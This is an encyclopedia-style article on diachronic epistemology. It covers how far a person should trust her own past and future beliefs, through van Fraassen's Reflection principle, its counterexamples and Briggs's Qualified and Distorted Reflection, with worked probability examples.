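# Trusting one's own past and future beliefs

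## Two questions about trusting oneself over time

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and reasonable belief, usually have other people in mind when they ask whose opinion to trust, such as a doctor, a witness, or a majority that disagrees. But a woman who used to think differently, or who expects to think differently next year, also has to decide how much her own past or future opinions should count in what she believes today.

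Richard Foley (2001), in *Past Opinion and Current Opinion*, imagines finding a diary in his attic that he last wrote in five years ago. It contains a long list of propositions he believed at the time. He still believes many of them, but a few surprise him because he had forgotten ever holding such views. The diary doesn't explain why he held them or how he came to. Foley asks whether the mere fact that he believed these things then gives him a reason to change his mind now. He calls this the diary problem.

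To discuss future opinions, Foley (2001), in *Future Opinion and Current Opinion*, uses the story of Ulysses and the Sirens from the *Odyssey*. The Sirens' songs drew sailors to throw themselves overboard and drown. The sorceress Circe had warned Ulysses, but he wanted to hear the songs, so he had his men plug their own ears with wax and tie him to the mast. Foley treats this as a story about desires, in which Ulysses knew the songs would make him want things he disapproved of beforehand. Foley calls the counterpart for opinions an epistemic Ulysses problem. Bas van Fraassen, whose work on future opinion started much of the later debate, tells the story in terms of beliefs. In van Fraassen (1995), *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, Ulysses believes that steering toward the rocks would be a disaster, but also that while the Sirens sing he will think the rocks lead to peace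 and happiness. Van Fraassen concedes that Homer gives no hint of what Ulysses was thinking. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, gives a more everyday case, in which a person is sure that she cannot drive safely after ten drinks and equally sure that after ten drinks she will think she can.

One question is how much weight an old opinion has now if the reasons for it are lost. The other is how much weight an opinion has now if one only foresees holding it. Ulysses should obviously ignore what he will think under the Sirens' influence. But a patient who somehow finds out today that tomorrow's laboratory results will convince her that she is ill would be foolish to stay calm until tomorrow. It is hard to say what distinguishes these two cases, and then which of them a five-year-old diary entry resembles more.

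### Credence and its expected future value

Most of the argument about these questions uses the vocabulary of Bayesian epistemology, which describes beliefs in terms of credences, or degrees of confidence from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). According to *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009), a person's credences at any one time should behave like probabilities. None should fall below 0, a claim that must be true should get 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, her credence that one or the other is true should equal the sum of her credences in each.

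Those rules apply to a single moment. For change over time, Bayesians add conditionalization, which says that if a person learns E and nothing more, her new credence in any claim A should equal her old credence in A given E. That is her old credence that A and E are both true, divided by her old credence in E. The entry *Conditionalization* in the *Blackwell Companion to Epistemology* describes two steps. First she sets her credence in every possibility that E excludes to 0, and then she scales up her credences in the rest so that they sum to 1 and keep their proportions to one another.

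A patient is about to be tested for an illness. One in ten people like her has it, so her credence that she is ill is 10%. The test comes out positive for 92% of people who have the illness and 12% of people who do not. Out of 1,000 such patients, 100 are ill, and 92 of those test positive. Of the 900 who are well, 108 test positive. That makes 200 positive results, of which 92, or 46%, belong to people who are ill. Of the 800 negative results, only 8, or 1%, belong to people who are ill. The table gives her credences in the four possibilities before the test and after each result.

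| Possibility | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, tests positive | 9.2% | 46% | 0% |
| Ill, tests negative | 0.8% | 0% | 1% |
| Well, tests positive | 10.8% | 54% | 0% |
| Well, tests negative | 79.2% | 0% | 99% |
| Total credence that she is ill | 10% | 46% | 1% |

Before the test, then, she knows that her credence will soon be either 46% or 1%. She does not know which, but she can say how likely each is: 20% for the positive result and 80% for the negative. Her expected future credence is the average of the two, each weighted by its likelihood:

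0.20 × 0.46 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.092 + 0.008 = 0.10

That is the credence she started with, and the match doesn't depend on the particular numbers. By the definition of conditional credence, multiplying the chance of a positive result by her credence that she is ill given a positive result yields her credence that she is ill *and* tests positive. The same goes for a negative result. Since she must test either positive or negative, the two products add up to her present credence that she is ill. As van Fraassen points out, the argument works for any number of possible pieces of evidence, so long as exactly one of them will turn up.

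A patient who plans to conditionalize can therefore be certain that she will change her mind, but she cannot expect to move up or down on average. A one-in-five chance of a 36-point rise offsets a four-in-five chance of a 9-point fall.

All this assumes that she expects to respond properly to the result. Suppose instead that she knows she is a worrier, and expects a positive result to raise her credence to 90% while a negative one still lowers it to 1%. Her expected future credence is then 18.8%. It would be odd for her to raise her present credence to 18.8% for that reason, since a tendency to panic is not a symptom of the illness. Like Ulysses, though to a lesser degree, she foresees having a belief that she should not defer to now.

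### Deferring to an opinion

The debate centers on deference, the strongest way of being guided by an opinion. To defer is to adopt an opinion because of whose it is. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, explains complete deference with a weather forecaster. If her probability for rain is 60%, so is his, and the same holds for any other probability she might give and any other claim about the weather. Elga calls this treating her as an expert, a term he borrows from earlier work.

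A listener can also treat a forecast as evidence and weigh it with everything else. Say she starts with a credence of 25% in rain, and thinks the forecaster is twice as likely to announce "60%" when rain is coming as when it is not. Hearing this forecast doubles her odds on rain from 1:3 to 2:3, which is a credence of 40%. Someone who thinks the same of the forecaster but starts at 50% ends at about 67%. Their final credences depend on their starting ones, whereas anyone who defers to the forecaster ends at 60%.

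Elga observes that this kind of deference involves trusting both the forecaster's information, because she knows everything relevant that he knows and more, and her judgment, meaning the way she gets from her information to an opinion. Either can fail without the other. A drunk forecaster may have excellent data but draw no sensible conclusion from it, while a sober one may reason well but lack a fact that Elga has, for instance that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. Elga also thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable outside idealized cases. For example, if the forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she had gone mad.

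The same choice arises with one's own opinions. A man who defers to his past self simply accepts what the diary entry says. If he treats the entry as evidence, he reasons that he probably had some grounds for it, asks how good his grounds tended to be then, and weighs this against what he knows now. He might also decide that the entry is irrelevant.

### Why opinions at two times differ

How much either opinion deserves trust depends a good deal on why the two differ. They can differ for three main reasons, each of which the patient can illustrate.

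New evidence is the simplest case. She gets a positive result and moves from 10% to 46%. Each opinion was right for the evidence she had at the time, but the later one rests on more evidence. Not everything that makes a person confident is evidence, even when it looks like it. Maher imagines a man named Persi who is about to toss a coin. If Persi can make the coin land as he likes, and will say which way he means it to land, then asking him is a way to learn the outcome. If he has no idea how it will land but is so eloquent that anyone who talks to him ends up believing him, asking him produces just as much certainty but teaches nothing. The conversation might be word for word the same in both cases, but only in the first is what Persi says connected to how the coin will land.

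People can also lose evidence. Ten years on, the patient has forgotten that she ever took the test, and her credence has drifted back to 10%. Her reasoning from what she remembers is sound, but her earlier opinion was better informed. Conditionalization does not allow for such a loss. As the *Blackwell Companion* entry notes, a person who follows that rule can never become less certain of something once she is certain of it, whatever she learns afterwards. Forgetting can also make people more sure of things. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, points out that someone who forgets a live possibility may become certain of the ones that are left, and that a person can also forget what is a sign of what, such as that a particular smell indicates poison.

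A person's beliefs can also change because she reasons better or worse from the same evidence. Suppose that on the day of the positive result the patient decides she is 92% likely to be ill, because the test catches 92% of the people who are. A week later she realizes that most people who take the test are well, and that their false alarms make up many of the positive results. She redoes the calculation and gets 46%. She has corrected an error without learning or forgetting any fact about her health or the test. Drink, fatigue and Siren songs make people reason worse.

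This last kind of difference is not always easy to evaluate. Briggs describes an agnostic who is deciding whether to enroll in a PhD program at the fictional William James University, where every professor is a voluntarist about belief (roughly, someone who thinks that people may choose to believe something when the evidence does not settle it). She thinks there is a 90% chance that life there would make her a theist. If it did, her reasoning would not have improved by her current standards, though it may have by the standards she would hold then. Spohn advises leaving the verdict in the first instance to the person herself, who must judge which of her two positions is better. That seems right, but it does not tell the agnostic what to do if her present and future selves would judge differently.

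Ulysses knows what is going to change his mind and that it has nothing to do with whether the rocks are safe. It is much harder for the man with the diary to know why his opinion changed. He may have learned something since, forgotten something, or become better or worse at reasoning. Over five years the cause is probably some of each, and the diary does not help him tell them apart.

### The main positions

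Van Fraassen defends the Reflection principle, on which a person should defer to her later self. Her credence in a claim, conditional on her later having credence r in it, should be r. Elga also ties her present opinion to her future one, but to what her later self would think if it also had the information she has now. Briggs requires Reflection only of someone who is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. Maher denies that Reflection is a general requirement of rationality.

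Spohn extends the idea to the past with a matching principle that a person whose opinions have changed for the worse should defer to her earlier ones. Foley bases the authority of both past and future opinions on the trust people place in their present ones. According to Gelfert's (2005) review in *Logical Analysis and History of Philosophy*, Foley holds that the present opinion prevails in a conflict unless there are special reasons to think the past or future self is better placed to judge.

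Preservationists hold that memory keeps a belief justified after the believer has forgotten her reasons for it, while their opponents hold that it is justified only if she still has support for it. A second dispute concerns time more generally. Defenders of the time-slice view hold that what it is rational for a person to believe at a given moment depends only on her mental state at that moment. On this view, her past and future beliefs bear on what she should believe now in much the same way as other people's beliefs do.

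## Van Fraassen's case for deferring to one's future opinion

Van Fraassen introduced Reflection in a 1984 paper, *Belief and the Will*. In symbols:

P(A | p_t(A) = x) = x

P stands for a person's credences now, and p_t for her credences at a later time t. The vertical bar means "on the supposition that". So if she supposes that tomorrow she will be 70% confident of rain on Sunday, on that supposition she must be 70% confident of it now. If she also has a credence about each opinion she might hold tomorrow, her credence now must equal her expected future credence.

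The patient waiting for her test result satisfies the formula as long as she plans to conditionalize, but the worrier does not. The worrier will be 90% confident tomorrow only if the result is positive. So when she supposes that she will be 90% confident, her credence should rise only to 46%, her present credence given a positive result, but Reflection requires it to rise to 90%.

Van Fraassen admitted that the principle looks unacceptable at first, because nobody would adopt it toward other people. If a woman hears that her neighbor will be 90% sure of rain tomorrow, she will want to know what he has seen and how well he judges the weather before she agrees with him. Reflection requires her to defer to her own future opinion without asking these questions. Van Fraassen still defended the principle, starting with an argument about bets.

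### The bets on Table Hands

The bets concern a horse called Table Hands. The bettor has a credence of 0.4 that tomorrow, before the race, she will have a credence of exactly 1/3 that the horse will win. She has a credence of 0.3 that this will happen and the horse will then lose. So on the supposition that tomorrow's credence in a win is 1/3, her credence that the horse will lose is 0.3 / 0.4 = 3/4. That leaves 1/4 for a win, but Reflection requires 1/3. Perhaps she expects the talk at the track to make her a little too confident.

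A bookmaker who knows these credences can sell her three bets today, each at a price she considers fair. If tomorrow her credence in a win is 1/3, he buys the first bet back, again at a price she considers fair.

| Bet | Price today | Return if tomorrow's credence is not 1/3 | Return if tomorrow's credence is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 if tomorrow's credence is 1/3 and the horse loses | 0.3 | 0 | 2/3 (sold back) |
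| Pays 3/4 if tomorrow's credence is not 1/3 | 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Pays 1/12 if tomorrow's credence is 1/3 | 0.4 × 1/12 = 1/30 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Total | 3/4 + 1/30 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

She pays 3/4 + 1/30 and gets back 3/4 whatever happens, so she is certain to lose 1/30 before the race even starts.

The first two bets amount to a ticket that costs 3/4 and pays 1 if the horse loses, with a full refund if tomorrow's credence is not 1/3. If it is 1/3, she will then be 2/3 confident that the horse will lose, so she will think 2/3 a fair price for the ticket. Selling it at that price loses her 1/12. The third bet spreads that loss so that she loses the same amount whether or not her credence is 1/3. The sure loss is always the gap between the two credences times the chance that she comes to have the later one, here 1/12 × 0.4. If the gap ran the other way, the bookmaker would take the other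 side of every bet. As van Fraassen later acknowledged, the statistician Michael Goldstein had independently given essentially the same argument for an equivalent principle.

Philosophers disagree about whether a loss that depends on trades on two different days shows that the bettor is irrational.

### Calibration

Van Fraassen's second argument is about calibration and doesn't involve money. A weather forecaster is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she announces 0.8, on 30% of the days for which she announces 0.3, and so on. Suppose she violates Reflection by being only 0.7 confident of rain on the supposition that she will announce 0.8 tomorrow. If she thinks the same about all her future announcements of 0.8, she is predicting rain on about 70% of the days for which she makes them, and so has ruled out perfect calibration in advance.

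This is embarrassing for a forecaster, but it is less clear that her current credence is mistaken. If she does tend to overstate the chance of rain by ten points, her 0.7 is accurate and she should fix the announcements. Raising today's credence to 0.8 to match them would make it inaccurate too. The argument is stronger against someone who could correct her announcements but doesn't.

### Opinions as commitments

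Even if both arguments succeed, it is still puzzling why a person should trust her future self in a way she would never trust a neighbor. Van Fraassen's solution, in the final section of the 1984 paper, is voluntarism about belief, the view that forming an opinion is partly an act of will. On this view, a woman who says that Table Hands will probably win is taking a stand, not describing her state of mind. Her statement is closer to a promise than to a report of a headache.

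If a man promises to repay a loan on Friday and adds that he probably won't, he has taken the promise back. Van Fraassen thinks something similar holds for promises and opinions a person has yet to form. In his view, she cannot call an outcome unlikely on the supposition that tomorrow she will promise to bring it about, or on the supposition that tomorrow she will express high confidence in it. She would be refusing in advance to stand behind her own judgment, and that undercuts her standing to make judgments at all. Reflection does not extend to the neighbor because she has made no commitments on his behalf.

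In the 1995 paper, van Fraassen illustrates the idea with a marriage proposal. The woman answers that she fully intends to marry her suitor, and that statistically 78% of such intentions lead to marriage when nothing outside the person's control gets in the way. The suitor may believe all of this and still have a problem, because she no longer seems to know what she will do. A person normally knows what she will do because she intends to do it, but this woman treats her intention as evidence, as an onlooker would.

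### General Reflection

By 1995 van Fraassen had stopped relying on Dutch book arguments. He thought that they rested on a model of decision-making that might well be too simple, and that a theory of opinion should not have to take on the difficulties of a theory of choice. He still considered bets a useful way to dramatize a problem.

He replaces them with a weather forecaster called Piero, who gives a forecast on the 6 p.m. news and an updated one at 8 the next morning. One evening Piero announces a 50% chance of rain. A listener reads the training manual in which he has written down his procedures and finds that whatever data come in overnight, the morning forecast will be below 20%. She would like to wait for the morning news before deciding whether to take an umbrella, but if she must decide now, she wants the evening forecast to be the best available estimate of the morning one. Piero's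 own procedures guarantee that it is not. We can see that something has gone wrong without anyone taking his money, and van Fraassen thinks that Piero's professional integrity should already make him want to revise the manual.

Van Fraassen also gives a version of the argument based on a forecaster's track record. Another forecaster announces "rain" when his probability is above 2/3 and "some chance of rain" when it is between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose that for each of 100 days he announces "rain" the evening before and "some chance of rain" that morning. If it rains on more than two thirds of those days, the morning announcements were too weak, and if it rains on fewer, the evening ones were too strong. Any forecaster might have a run like this through bad luck, but a forecaster's rules are bad if they make it inevitable.

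Van Fraassen draws from this his General Reflection Principle. A person's present opinion about an event must lie within the range of opinions that, as far as she can now tell, she might later have about it. Anyone who plans to conditionalize satisfies the principle automatically, but van Fraassen does not think rational people have to conditionalize. He wants to know what rules apply to someone who changes her mind in other ways, and General Reflection is part of his answer.

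Van Fraassen derives the 1984 formula from this principle for anyone with exact credences who will know what they are. The principle looks much weaker than the original, since the worrier's present 10% lies between the 1% and the 90% she might reach tomorrow, but by "opinion" he means expected values as well as credences. Suppose a bet counts only if the worrier is 90% confident tomorrow that she is ill, in which case it pays her 10 cents if she is ill and costs her 90 cents if she is well. If she is 90% confident tomorrow, she will value the bet at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0 cents. If she is not, the bet doesn't count, and she will again value it at 0. Today she thinks there is a 20% chance that it will count, and that if it does, she is 46% likely to be ill. So today she values it at 0.2 × (0.46 × 10 − 0.54 × 90) = −8.8 cents, which is outside the range of values she might give it tomorrow,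 since those are all 0. This holds even if she never makes the bet, as long as she has a view of what it is worth.

General Reflection is more permissive mainly for people whose opinions are vague. Someone might think only that rain is between two and three times as likely as not, which puts her credence somewhere between 2/3 and 3/4. Van Fraassen uses this vagueness to deal with forgetting. A man who is sure he ate a croissant this morning can expect that in a year he will have a definite opinion about how often he ate croissants, but none about this particular morning. That future opinion would be completely vague, covering the whole range from 0 to 1, so it doesn't conflict with his certainty now. A person with exact credences may expect to be overconfident at some times and underconfident at others, but the two have to balance out.

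### The reply to Ulysses

Ulysses seems to violate even the general principle, because he is sure he will change his mind about the rocks. Richard Jeffrey, another Bayesian philosopher, proposed restricting Reflection to changes of mind that the person herself considers reasonable. Van Fraassen wanted to keep the principle unchanged and argue that such cases do not violate it.

If a person believes she will be dead or in a coma at the later time, she expects to have no opinions then, and Reflection does not apply. Van Fraassen thinks some people who are awake and talking are in much the same position. A man who repeats what a hypnotist has planted in his mind is not expressing what he thinks. Ulysses under the influence of the Sirens arguably isn't expressing an opinion either.

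For people who will still be in control, van Fraassen has a different answer. He imagines a scientist who rejects materialism (roughly, the view that everything is physical) and whose team has just discovered that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe it. She also learns that her own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks she should say that, being forewarned, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons, rather than predict, as it seems she should, that she will become a materialist for no good reason. He compares her to people who predict rain when their chilblains hurt and who, if the chilblains get worse, wait for more pain before predicting it. Likewise, the scientist may feel drawn to materialism without taking the feeling for her considered opinion. If the deficiency is so strong that she can no longer tell the feeling from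 her opinion, she is not in control and the answer about hypnosis applies.

Van Fraassen therefore has a reply to any counterexample. If the person can manage her opinions at the later time, she should commit herself to managing them well. If she can't, whatever she says then is not really her opinion.

This works fairly well for the scientist, since people who know about a bias can sometimes correct for it. It works less well for Maher's drinker, who regards his overconfidence after ten drinks as truly his own. Van Fraassen replies that the case is unrealistic, because drink sometimes makes people gloomy instead of overconfident, and because ten drinks is not so far from the extreme cases. But he admits that a slippery slope leads from here to cases his reply does not clearly cover. The worrier seems to be one of them. She reaches a real opinion by thinking about a real test result, but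 she thinks about such results badly. She may resolve to do better, but if she has panicked at every previous result, her resolution is a poor predictor of what she will do. Van Fraassen could deny that her 90% would be a genuine opinion. But then "genuine" starts to mean "formed in a way that she now approves of", and his defense becomes hard to distinguish in practice from Jeffrey's restriction.

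Van Fraassen allows that a person can foresee violating Reflection without being hypnotized or drunk. She can expect that she will be able to manage her opinions rationally but won't bother, just as someone can think it wrong to cheat on his taxes and know that he will. Van Fraassen counts this as irrational, but he writes that being irrational is human and normally permissible.

### Foreseeing one's change of mind as a plain fact

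The main objection to this is that people can often predict their future opinions, as they can other events. A woman can know that she will be too trusting after a long flight, just as she can know that she will be thirsty. It is hard to see how a commitment could oblige her to ignore that knowledge.

Van Fraassen tries to meet the objection with G. E. Moore's paradox. The sentence "It will rain tomorrow, and I do not believe that it will rain tomorrow" could easily be true, but nobody can coherently believe it of herself. The two halves do not contradict each other, but the speaker expresses a belief in the first and denies having it in the second. Probabilities behave in the same way. If a person always knows her present credences, her credence in the conjunction "A is true and my present credence in A is x" can never be higher than x. Van Fraassen thinks that violations of Reflection are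 incoherent in this broader sense, even when everything the person foresees about herself is true.

But the absurdity seems to vanish when the second half of the sentence is about a future belief. "I won't be able to drive after ten drinks, and by then I'll think I can" is sensible to say while handing over the car keys. Van Fraassen notes that Moore's paradox concerns only current opinion. In his notation, the outer P expresses the person's present stand, while the p_t inside it states a fact about what she will think later, so it isn't obvious why her present stand should settle what she makes of that fact. The comparison with promises has a similar weakness. People say things like "If I promise you anything at the party tonight, don't count on it", and their friends understand them.

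Van Fraassen answers that asking how a person will manage her opinions is not like asking whether her hair will turn grey. That seems right when she can do something about how she manages them, since a prediction can then become an excuse. When she can't, two later philosophers offer readings on which she can accept the facts about her future opinions and Reflection still has a use. Beardman (2013), in *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle*, agrees with the general view that Reflection, as a rule about how much authority to give one's future self, does not apply to people with ordinary epistemic failings. But she thinks this view misses what Reflection is for. In her account, it concerns what people mean when they avow a belief, and it limits the ways in which a person can endorse her future self as a thinker.

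Hinchman (2012), in *Reflection, Disagreement, and Context*, says more about when the limits apply. He distinguishes merely expecting to hold an opinion from projecting oneself into the later deliberation, which means treating it as a continuation of one's present thinking and taking responsibility for it now. In his main example, someone has an unimportant check to deposit on a Friday afternoon. She seems to remember once being in her bank on a Saturday, and concludes that it is open on Saturdays. A reliable but touchy courier then offers to deposit the check for her, provided she continues to consider the question settled. There will be a nasty scene if she refuses, and an equally nasty one if she accepts and the bank turns out to be closed. The question now matters a great deal, and her vague memory is no longer enough to settle it. If she had foreseen the offer, she could not have settled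 the question in the first place.

In a second version, the courier cares only about whether she will regard the matter as settled on some future Friday. If she considers the question now from her position on that Friday, she can see that her memory won't be enough to settle it then. So she can't close the question now, which is more or less what Reflection requires. But Hinchman also considers a young person who expects to grow conservative with age, or to stop thinking, after having children, that the suburbs are for sellouts. She expects to weigh the same evidence differently, not to get better evidence. Unless she takes responsibility for that later outlook, her expectation doesn't affect what she should think now.

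Hinchman thinks the story of Ulysses has misled both sides. Ulysses has already concluded that he should sail past the Sirens, and he worries that he won't carry out the decision. Intentions, unlike beliefs, have to be carried out later, so a condition on forming intentions doesn't automatically apply to beliefs.

This is probably the best reply to the objection, because it accepts that a person can predict her own change of mind as a plain fact and still explains why she has reason to defer to some of her later opinions. But it concedes a lot, since projecting oneself into a later outlook is often optional. Hinchman conjectures that people have to do so for at least some of their future selves, but does not say which. Spohn says it is by now well known that Reflection holds only under restrictions.

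Commitment also does little to explain the case where deferring to a future opinion makes the most sense. The patient trusts tomorrow's 46% because she would reach it only after a positive result. If her doctor were going to see the result and reason from it as she would, she should trust the doctor's 46% just as much, although she has made no commitments on the doctor's behalf.

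## Deferring only to a future self who learns and reasons well

The patient can trust tomorrow's 46%, whether it is her own or her doctor's, because it will come from a real test result and sound reasoning. This suggests a weaker version of Reflection, which requires a person to defer to a later opinion only if she expects to reach it by learning something true and reasoning well from it. Several philosophers have proposed versions of this, mostly in response to counterexamples.

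### Six counterexamples

Van Fraassen remarked in 1995 that his critics' examples mainly resembled the story of Ulysses. Briggs finds more variety in the examples and sorts them into six types.

David Christensen imagines a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Under Reflection, a woman who is certain that she will soon take LSQ should already be 99% confident that she can fly this way. She shouldn't be, since taking the drug is no evidence that she can fly.

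William Talbott's example involves ordinary forgetting. A man eating spaghetti for dinner knows that he will later remember only that he has it for about one dinner in ten. His credence that he had spaghetti that night will then be 10%, so Reflection requires him to have a credence of 10% now, while he is eating it.

Frank Arntzenius imagines monks who take a traveler to Shangri-La by the mountains if a fair coin lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the journey with memories of mountains. She is now on the mountain road. When she arrives, she will remember her journey correctly, but because she would have the same memories either way, she will be only 50% confident that she came by the mountains. Reflection requires her to be 50% confident now, even though she can see the mountains.

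In Briggs's version of Maher's story about Persi, a persuasive magician, the listener is 90% sure that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and she will become certain of whatever he tells her. Reflection requires her now to be certain of heads on the supposition that she will later be certain of it, even though Persi may be guessing.

In an example Briggs adapts from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that they are right to. Reflection requires her to lower her confidence before anyone has raised an objection.

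Briggs adds the example of an agnostic who is thinking of enrolling at William James University. On the supposition that a few years there will make her 90% confident that God exists, Reflection requires her to be 90% confident now, as if enrolling were evidence that God exists.

### Qualified Reflection

In most of these cases the person can say what will be wrong with her later opinion. Briggs turns this into a formal restriction called Qualified Reflection:

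P(A | p_t(A) = r) = r

provided that, for every body of evidence B that she might acquire by time t,

1. P(p_t(A | B) = P(A | B)) = 1
2. P(B | p_t(B) = 1) = 1

The first condition is that she is certain her later credence in A given B will match her present one, so that she will respond to the evidence as she now thinks she should. The second is that she is certain she will not become sure of false evidence. She expects to violate the first condition if LSQ simply inflates her confidence, and the second if it makes her believe falsehoods that would justify that confidence.

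Briggs proves the principle from the probability axioms and three idealizing assumptions: the person knows her own credences, exactly one of the possible bodies of evidence will turn up, and she can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to respond to it. The proof begins by listing all the bodies of evidence that would bring her to credence r in A. To suppose that she will have credence r is to suppose that she will learn one of them. By the principle's second condition, she will learn only what is true, so she is supposing that one of them is true. By the first condition, her present credence in A given any one of them is r. Her credence in A given that one of them is true is an average of those credences, so it is also r.

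The conditions concern what she expects, which may differ from what she will do. If she will conditionalize flawlessly but doubts that she will, she is free to violate Reflection.

Briggs intends the two conditions to capture what others had proposed less formally. Ned Hall requires that a person expect to receive true evidence and to respond to it rationally, which is very close to Briggs's conditions. Elga, as Briggs reports, asks whether the person trusts both her future memory and her future judgment. Simon Evnine requires that she know her beliefs will improve.

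Evnine's condition seems to cover more cases than Briggs's. If the patient who mistakenly took a positive result to mean that she was 92% likely to be ill had expected to redo the calculation more carefully a week later, she would have expected her beliefs to improve and had good reason to defer to the new answer. But she would fail Briggs's first condition, because her later credence given a positive result would differ from her present one. That condition judges the later self by the present self's standards, so it doesn't cover a later self whose standards are better.

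### Foreseen forgetting

The man eating spaghetti fails the first condition too, so Qualified Reflection does not apply to him. Elga thinks that a principle about future opinions should not simply leave such cases out. When his forecaster doesn't know that he has been seeding the clouds, he shouldn't adopt her probability for rain, but he should adopt the one she would give if she knew. Elga calls this treating her as a guru, as opposed to an expert, and proposes that people treat their future selves in the same way:

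P(H | I will have credences P′ at t) = P′(H | X)

Here X is everything the person knows now and will not know at t. If the spaghetti eater's later self were told what is on the plate tonight, he would be sure it was spaghetti, so the spaghetti eater should be sure now. The same goes for the traveler on the mountain road.

Elga needs a further amendment for people who lose track of time. A passenger without a watch is 50% confident that her train will ever arrive, and sure that if it does, it will arrive in exactly one hour. After 55 minutes she will suspect that the hour might already be up, and her confidence will have dropped to perhaps 40%. She can foresee this drop, but it gives her no reason to be only 40% confident at the start. Giving the later self her present information doesn't help, because the later self still won't know what time it is. Elga's amendment is that her confidence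 now should match her later self's confidence conditional on exactly 55 minutes having passed.

Spohn's simpler rule is to keep whichever of the two positions one considers superior. Suppose a woman knows that her dental appointment is on Tuesday, but foresees that she may be confused tomorrow and think it is on Wednesday. Even on the supposition that she will be sure of Wednesday, she should keep believing Tuesday. Once she is confused, she should return to her earlier belief if she finds out what it was. If she knows that her memory has got worse but can't recall her old opinion, her credence now should be the average of the credences she might have had then, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. So she can't coherently say that the appointment is probably on Wednesday but that yesterday she was quite sure it was on Tuesday. Spohn took a similar approach in an earlier article, *The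 Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, which ends with the Shangri-La case.

The rule works only if one position is better than the other. Spohn argues that a change of mind is never neutral, because a change for no good reason is a change for the worse. But a change can be good in one respect and bad in another. In his example, someone learns that he has a date with the president on Friday and at the same moment forgets that he has already agreed to meet the vice-president then. Spohn suggests treating this as two changes, but admits that he has no general solution for cases where forgetting comes first and learning second. In those cases, the person would have to work out what he would have believed if he had learned the new fact without forgetting the old one. Elga's rule seems better suited to this, since it in effect restores what the later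 self has forgotten, but it still requires complete trust in the later self's judgment.

### How much error to expect

Briggs's conditions require certainty, and almost nobody is certain that she will never be tired, drunk or forgetful. Taken strictly, then, Qualified Reflection hardly ever applies to real people. Briggs's solution is to correct the later opinion by the error one expects in it, a rule called Distorted Reflection:

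P(A | p_t(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which the person now expects r to exceed the credence that her later evidence supports. It is an average over all the ways she might reach r, each weighted by its likelihood. D is negative if she expects r to be too low.

If the worrier's opinion tomorrow is 90%, D is 0.44, because she will reach 90% only after a result that supports 46%. If it is 1%, D is 0, because she reacts correctly to a negative result. She should therefore defer to tomorrow's opinion if it is 1%, but correct it to 46% if it is 90%.

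If Persi reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows the result, a 5% chance that he has guessed correctly, and a 5% chance that he has guessed incorrectly. The listener will be certain of heads, but her evidence supports a credence of only 0.95, so D is 0.05. Her credence in heads, conditional on becoming certain of it, should therefore be 0.95.

Briggs also considers a version in which Persi talks faster when he is guessing, and the listener believes him anyway. There is a 45% chance that he will report heads slowly, in which case she will be right to be certain. There is a 5% chance that he will report heads quickly, in which case she will be certain when her evidence supports only 50%. So D = (0.45 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.5) / 0.5, which is again 0.05. D is the same whether she is slightly overconfident every time he reports heads or badly overconfident one time in ten.

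In one version of the LSQ case, the woman thinks there is a 0.1% chance that God will descend from the clouds and tell her that she can fly. If that happened, she would rightly be 99% confident that she could. Otherwise, the evidence supports 0.1% confidence. If she takes LSQ, she will believe that God has spoken whether or not he has.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that she will take the drug. Out of 100,000 cases, God speaks in 100. In the other 99,900, she takes the drug in 999. So there are 1,099 cases in which she ends up 99% confident, and in 999 of them her confidence is too high by 0.989. D is 0.989 × 999/1,099, or about 0.90, which leaves a credence of about 9%. The table gives the results for other chances of taking the drug.

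| Chance that she takes LSQ | Expected error D | Present credence that she can fly, supposing she will be 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.494 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.899 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.987 | 0.3% |
| 100% | 0.988 | 0.2% |

If she is certain to take the drug, she will be 99% confident whatever happens, so supposing that she will be gives her no new information, and she keeps her current credence. Even a 1% chance of taking the drug removes most of the later opinion's authority, because God is ten times less likely to speak to her than she is to take it. It is easy to discredit a foreseen opinion that only very unusual evidence could justify, which is probably why Elga would not believe a forecast of eggplants even from a forecaster he generally trusts.

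D can also be 0 for someone who expects to make mistakes. Briggs discusses Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock's character Rational Joe, who sometimes gives his evidence too much weight and sometimes too little, and corrects himself whenever he notices. He expects the two kinds of error to balance, so he obeys Reflection without thinking himself infallible. Briggs replies that, unlike Joe, most people know of faults in their thinking that they can't get rid of, so it would be unwise for them to copy him. Someone whose D is 0 because her expected errors cancel out defers to her future self because she has no useful information about which way it will be wrong, rather than because she trusts its judgment.

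The errors also have to balance at each credence she might reach, not just overall. Suppose the patient tends to round, so she will be 50% confident after a positive result and 0% after a negative one. Her expected future credence is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.10, the same as her current credence. But if she supposes that she will be 50% confident, her credence should be 46%, so she violates Reflection in its original form even though her average is right.

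### Reflection as a test of learning

Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, instead takes a violation of the principle to show that a person does not expect to form her later opinions rationally. Ulysses violates it, and rightly, because he expects to be irrational near the Sirens. Nothing follows from this violation about what he should believe now. Huttegger interprets van Fraassen's bets the same way, and Briggs similarly argues that they can reveal self-doubt in a person whose beliefs are coherent.

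Huttegger's version also covers a person who can't list the evidence she might get, such as someone who plans to think about a question for a week. Brian Skyrms calls this black-box learning, because she can describe in advance only the credences she might end up with. Briggs's proof doesn't cover this case, since it starts from a list of possible bodies of evidence.

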